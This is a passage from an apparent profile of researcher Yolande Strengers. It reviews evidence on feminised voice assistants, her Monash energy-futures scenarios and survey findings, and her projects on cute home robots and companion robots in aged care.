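Earlier studies were similarly mixed. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) had 40 people use a simulated smart speaker. Men interrupted the assistant more than women did when it made mistakes, whatever the gender of its voice, but they preferred a feminine assistant to a masculine one when it apologised. In *Most AI assistants are feminine and its fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa cites another 2023 experiment, in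 which 18% of interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one and 2% for a robot without a gender.

Vijeyarasa also reports that the feminised chatbot of the Brazilian bank Bradesco received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. Without the total number of messages, this figure is little help in judging how common such behaviour is. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that Apple, Amazon and Google do not release users' conversations with their assistants, so outside researchers cannot measure how often people abuse the assistants.

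### Effects on the treatment of women

The most serious claim in *The Smart Wife*, that people will carry their behaviour towards assistants over to women, has the least evidence behind it. *Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), an undergraduate thesis with 202 participants, tested whether talking to a female-voiced or sycophantic AI strengthened people's gender stereotypes. It found no such effect, and participants rated the male-coded AI as warmer. Feuer notes that a single brief conversation cannot settle the question. Strengers and Kennedy are worried about years of daily use, starting in childhood for some people, and one session could easily miss an effect that builds up so slowly.

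Lima and Morisseau, who cite the book, also found little evidence that people who are abusive to assistants become abusive to other people. They discuss a 2018 study by Strait and colleagues, which found that people who were abusive about robots on Twitter were also more abusive in their other tweets. The researchers attributed this to antisocial personalities. If they were right, abuse of an assistant would often reflect how someone already behaves, and changing the assistant's voice would do little to protect the women around that person.

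Lima and Morisseau do think sexist remarks to an assistant could do harm when other people hear them, since listeners may take them as a sign of what is acceptable. This is more relevant to a smart speaker in a family kitchen than to a private chat on a phone. They also cite a 2021 study by Winkle and colleagues in which robots that behaved in a feminist way reduced gender bias in boys and seemed more credible to girls. This gives the idea of a reboot some support, although it does not prove that docile assistants cause sexism.

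In March 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid tried to make Alexa more assertive with a feature that responds to insults by explaining why they are sexist. Lima and Morisseau expect such efforts to backfire, because people tend to resist messages that seem designed to control them. They also suspect that companies use such features to look progressive without changing much else. Vijeyarasa also distrusts voluntary measures, and wants laws that require companies to assess the gendered effects of their products, with penalties for failing to reduce the harm.

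Regulators would need better evidence to decide which features to restrict. Lima and Morisseau recommend experiments that compare how people treat humans and machines, combined with studies that follow users over time. To test the claim in *The Smart Wife*, researchers could randomly assign households a feminine, masculine or neutral assistant for a year or more, and observe how household members treat women before and after.

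## Research at Monash on future energy use and home robots

### Pets in a 2050 energy scenario

Electricity companies build networks that last for decades, so their planners need to estimate how much power people will use in 2050 and at what times of day. Strengers had used the idea of Resource Man to criticise how these companies pictured their present customers. Before she left RMIT, she had also begun to question how they pictured future customers, using pets as her main example.

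CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had produced four energy scenarios for 2050 based on different combinations of data and technology. Strengers told the University of Brighton interviewers that she had thought, "that's great, but how are people going to live in 30 years' time?" She looked for changes in daily life that could upset the scenarios. Australia has one of the highest rates of pet ownership in the world, and owners increasingly treat animals like people. Her fieldwork suggested that some had begun to heat or cool the house for their pets. In a talk at the DEMAND Centre, she also mentioned air-conditioned kennels and owners who left a robot vacuum cleaner running so that their pets could ride on it.

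She hypothesised that pets could flatten peak demand by 2050. Demand peaks on hot days partly because many people turn on their air conditioners at about the same time, when they get home. If the air conditioners had already been running since morning to keep pets cool, demand would jump less. Companies are installing smart grids partly to deal with such peaks, so with flatter demand they might not need some of the technology in CSIRO's scenarios.

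A household can lower its peak demand and still use more electricity. Suppose an air conditioner draws 2 kilowatts for four hours in the evening, but only 1 kilowatt if it runs for twelve hours from the morning. Its peak draw would halve, but its daily use would rise from 8 to 12 kilowatt hours. Strengers gave no such figures in the interview. She chose pets as an example partly because they were provocative, but thinking about them also led her to practical questions, such as whether a cooling mat or access to a cellar would keep an animal comfortable with less electricity.

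### Digital Energy Futures

Strengers applied the same approach to the whole home in Digital Energy Futures, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Monash University put the project's budget at A$2.3 million, of which the ARC grant covered about a third. The partners were Ausgrid and AusNet Services, which run electricity networks in New South Wales and Victoria, and Energy Consumers Australia, which represents customers.

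Sarah Pink, who led the project with her, is a digital ethnographer and anthropologist who studies how people imagine the future. Practice theorists are good at explaining how a routine became normal, but they cannot observe one that does not exist yet. Pink's design anthropology offered a way to study people's expectations instead, by giving participants an imagined future to react to and then asking them to change it. In the workshops Monash University planned for the project, participants would playfully imagine themselves in the energy industry's scenarios before making their own. Researchers can learn from their answers what participants value and would resist, although people are often wrong about how they will live in 2050.

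The researchers first reviewed 64 industry reports. According to Ausgrid's *Digital Energy Futures*, they then interviewed 36 Ausgrid and 36 AusNet households by video in 2020. They identified 45 trends, added questions to Energy Consumers Australia's national survey and held workshops in 10 local areas.

Many of the trends involved people doing more at home. Monash University's *The future home* describes households buying air purifiers because of bushfire smoke, pollen or coronavirus, and setting up home cinemas and gaming equipment. When family members use devices in separate rooms, they may heat or cool more of the house. The pandemic probably made some of these changes look more permanent than they were, since the interviews took place while many people were stuck at home. But many participants expected the changes to last, and working from home, at least, was still common in 2025.

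Strengers, Kaviani and colleagues (2023) analysed 46 industry scenarios for the final report, *Digital Energy Futures*, and wrote four of their own in response.

| Scenario | Industry assumption | How people live instead | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature Comforts (2030) | Customers want to be self-sufficient | High living costs keep people at home, where they add devices and living space | Demand rises, and automated devices ignore the grid's needs |
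| Sharing the Load (2030) | Customers with solar panels and batteries manage their own supply and demand | People share energy and join community schemes | More people take part, in more varied ways |
| Hunkering Down (2050) | Automated homes keep the grid stable | People who can afford it shelter at home in extreme weather | Households override the automation when the grid is under strain |
| Sunrises and Siestas (2050) | Technology solves the problem, and daily life adapts to the system | Work and school move to cooler hours, and people use shared public places | Routines follow the supply of renewable power |

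Each scenario follows the same three fictional households: the well-off Johnson family, retirees Ruth and Robert, and Xinyi, who rents a city apartment on a low income and lives with her cat, Mimi. Following specific households makes inequality harder to overlook than in a forecast for the average customer. For example, Xinyi cannot install solar panels because she does not own her roof.

Monash described the project's scenarios as "not intended to predict the future", so it would be unfair to score them as forecasts, but they contain claims that researchers can test. In *What does putting “consumers at the centre” of the energy transition really mean*, Kaviani, Strengers and colleagues explain that in the Hunkering Down scenario, people charge their cars and batteries because they fear an outage, which causes unpredictable peaks. A network company could look for these peaks in its own data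 from before a storm.

It is less clear how much the partners used the work. The original plan included a stage in which the researchers would help Ausgrid and AusNet build the findings into their forecasting methods. The final report lists six stages, none of which includes this step, and presents the scenarios as narratives that forecasters could model. Ausgrid said the research would help inform its forecasting and demand management.

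Three other Victorian networks, CitiPower, Powercor and United Energy, commissioned a follow-up study for their 2026–2031 proposals to the energy regulator. The study drew on 36 households and 1,325 survey responses, according to Monash University's *Shifting lifestyle trends boost Victorians' demand for energy*. Renate Vogt, a general manager at CitiPower and Powercor, called the energy needs of pets one of its most surprising findings, and said the companies would not normally have considered them in their forecasts. The companies were also reviewing their approach to demand management because more households were installing life-support machines and other caring devices. Neither Vogt nor Ausgrid gave an example of a forecast that had changed.

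### Scenarios for Future Living

Strengers now leads a successor project, Scenarios for Future Living, which runs from December 2024 to December 2027. Monash University's *Scenarios for Future Living* says the project will integrate qualitative research into energy models, the step missing from the earlier project's final list. RACE for 2030, a cooperative research centre for clean energy, funds the work. The partners include CSIRO, two universities in Sydney, several network companies and two state governments.

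The project's first national survey also makes up for the small samples in the earlier fieldwork. *Household and home businesses research* (Kaviani, Strengers and Dahlgren, 2025) reports answers from 5,012 people, weighted to match the census. One subject was vehicle-to-grid technology, which lets an electric car send power back to the grid when demand is high. Among people who owned an electric car or planned to buy one, 43% were somewhat willing and 26% very willing to let a third party control this.

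However, 84% of people wanted some form of control or override for future smart appliances, including 17% who would not use smart systems at all. Another 12% preferred automation without an override. Among those who favoured automation with an override, 72% said they would take control in extreme weather or an emergency, and 67% in hot weather. Networks may need the cars most during a heatwave, so a planner who counted on every willing owner would probably overestimate the available power.

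These answers fit Hunkering Down but do not independently confirm it, because the researchers who wrote the survey had also worked on the scenario and based their questions partly on the earlier research. Respondents were also describing what they would do with technology that few of them had used. Attitudes to control made only a modest difference to people's willingness to join vehicle-to-grid. Of those happy with automation and no override, 33% were very willing to take part, compared with 22% of those who wanted full control over their appliances.

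The survey also gives some support to Sharing the Load. Asked about using more electricity when solar power was abundant, 26% of respondents said they would do so to benefit the community, close to the 31% who would do so for a financial incentive. Respondents also thought it fairly easy to move dishwashing and laundry to another time but much harder to move cooking and showering, as families had told Nicholls and Strengers years earlier.

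*Automation in electric vehicle futures* (Pink, Korsmeyer and colleagues, 2025), which Strengers co-wrote, also questions the expectation in industry and government that electric cars will become part of fully automated energy systems.

### The home-robot fellowship

Strengers's other main current project is her ARC Future Fellowship on "cute" home helper robots, where she works with Jessie Liu. In *The Smart Wife*, she and Kennedy concentrated on feminised machines. The new project includes robots that resemble pets or small children, and humanoids that may eventually do housework. Monash University's *Home helper robots* sets out four stages for the project.

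The first is a study of how companies imagine and sell the robots. The researchers are analysing advertisements, websites and demonstrations, mostly from the United States, South Korea, Japan and China, and visiting trade shows and museums. In 2025 they went to iREX, a large robot exhibition in Japan, where they saw Groove X's Lovot and Panasonic's Nikobo. They also visited a Lovot museum and café in Tokyo.

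For the second stage, the researchers are watching "unboxing" videos, in which people open and try out a new product on camera. These show the first encounter with a robot, which a researcher who visits later would miss. But many are by influencers in the United States who received the product early and have an audience to entertain, so the videos are better evidence of how ideas about cute robots spread than of what ordinary owners feel.

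Next, Monash University plans to involve about 18 households over two years, divided into early adopters, families with young children, and people aged 65 or over. Each household will take part for three to five months, with home visits, interviews, video activities and workshops about the future. If the groups are equal, each will have only six households, too few to show how common any reaction is. The study's length is more useful because it may let the researchers see what happens once the novelty wears off. In the smart-plug trial, about a quarter of households got their devices working and then stopped using them.

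In the last stage, Strengers will combine the results to develop theory and design advice. The marketing and video analyses are under way, but Monash's project pages list no published findings yet, including on how Australians live with these robots.

### Why cuteness matters

Strengers wants to know how a robot's appearance shapes people's relationships with it. Other researchers had already argued that cuteness could make people too trusting. Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, lecturers at Victoria University of Wellington, described cute design as an emotional "path of least resistance" (RNZ, *Dr Cherie Lacey and Dr Catherine Caudwell*, 2017). They argued that people hand over personal data, knowingly or not, in return for intimacy and companionship.

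According to a 2017 article in The Conversation, a cute robot can seem weak and in need of protection, so its owner feels in charge and is more likely to treat it as family. Meanwhile, its cameras and microphones may be collecting data for a company much more powerful than the owner. The article cites the media scholar Luke Stark, who argued that people worry less about privacy when they feel warmly towards a device.

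The article also says that designers had deliberately "stunted or enfeebled" robots such as Jibo and Kuri, since it was entirely possible to build one that could do everything. It is very doubtful that anyone could have built such a robot in 2017. Arms are expensive and hard to control, and the robots on sale still could not do some ordinary chores when *The Smart Wife* came out three years later. Companies may have made their robots cute partly to excuse limits they could not overcome.

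Designers can also use apparent weakness for harmless ends. *Choreographing Trash Cans* (2025) describes Michio Okada's "weak robots", including a rubbish bin that needs passers-by to pick up litter for it. The paper also cites Lacey and Caudwell's view that cuteness can be a "dark" pattern, a design that steers people against their own interests. In the home, whether cuteness is harmful depends largely on what the company gains from the owner's affection. An owner who keeps a camera running because the robot seems lonely loses privacy, which is a greater loss than the effort of picking up litter.

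There is better evidence that cuteness affects people's feelings than that it makes them give up data. Aarhus University's *Artifact-inspired social robots* cites research showing that a childlike appearance can evoke strong emotions and make robots seem friendlier and more trustworthy. It can also seem patronising, so the Aarhus researchers are designing robots that look more like household objects. Researchers could test the privacy argument by giving some households a cute robot and others a plain one with the same sensors, then comparing what people let the robots record.

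The subject has become more urgent as companies release new robots. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* article by Ryan Calo, who warned that home robots would exploit people's tendency to bond with cute things. He thought the basic problem with any technology in the home was that "someone else designed and controls it".

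### Companion robots in aged care

A cute appearance may be what makes a robot useful to someone with dementia. The MIT Press Reader's *I Bought a Robot Cat for My Rabbit* describes the Joy for All cat, which is meant to calm people, keep them company and give them something to look after. People in care homes receive a lot of help and may have few chances to care for anyone else. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *My parents dementia felt like the end of joy*, a journalist praises robot makers for seeking new ways to connect and have fun with people who have dementia. The journalist's father, a war veteran, would yell and swear when a nurse cooed at him, so a childlike robot would not suit everyone.

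Critics worry that such robots deceive people who cannot easily tell a machine from an animal. Staff can reduce this risk by explaining what the robot is. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of the research, cites a study by Gustafsson and colleagues in which caregivers presented the robot JustoCat as a robotic pet and showed people how to make it purr. Someone with severe dementia may soon forget the explanation but still enjoy stroking the robot.

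A robot cat can be comforting without an internet connection. Hyodol and ElliQ, two robots mentioned in Strengers's project, have more practical uses, including medication reminders, and could help older people stay in their own homes. But if such a robot also records a person's health and habits, that person needs to know who receives the information. Strengers and Pink were part of a team that won two awards in 2021 for "Smart Homes for Seniors", a project on design for independent living.

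### Strengers's public views on the risks of AI

Strengers's stated concerns about AI mostly relate to everyday life. She describes her fellowship as a study of the "opportunities and risks" of home robots and human-like AI, and its intended benefits include better consumer protections. Monash University's profile of her and its pages on her projects contain no statement on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or general AI regulation.

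In Monash University's *Climate risks deepen energy hardships as Australians’ changing lives reshape transition* (2025), Strengers said automation could protect people at home and make the grid more reliable as the climate changes, but "only if households feel confident they can step in when they need to". In AusNet Services' *Final Digital Energy Futures report helps plan low carbon future*, she also warned that the energy transition will not affect everyone equally. Her Monash profile lists equity and inclusion as a main focus of her research on emerging technologies.

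Her concern about how much electricity new technology needs connects her two lines of research. In 2025 she co-wrote an article on the energy implications of AI in schools. She also helped write a Scenarios for Future Living report that includes a scenario in which older Australians rely on remote monitoring and assistive robots at home. In Monash University's *Emerging technologies disconnected from our future climate-constrained energy realities, new report finds*, she said companies often present such technologies as solutions to climate problems, although they are "deeply dependent on the very systems that are under increasing stress". For example, a robot that reminds someone to take their medicine could run out of power during a heatwave blackout, when that person may need help most.
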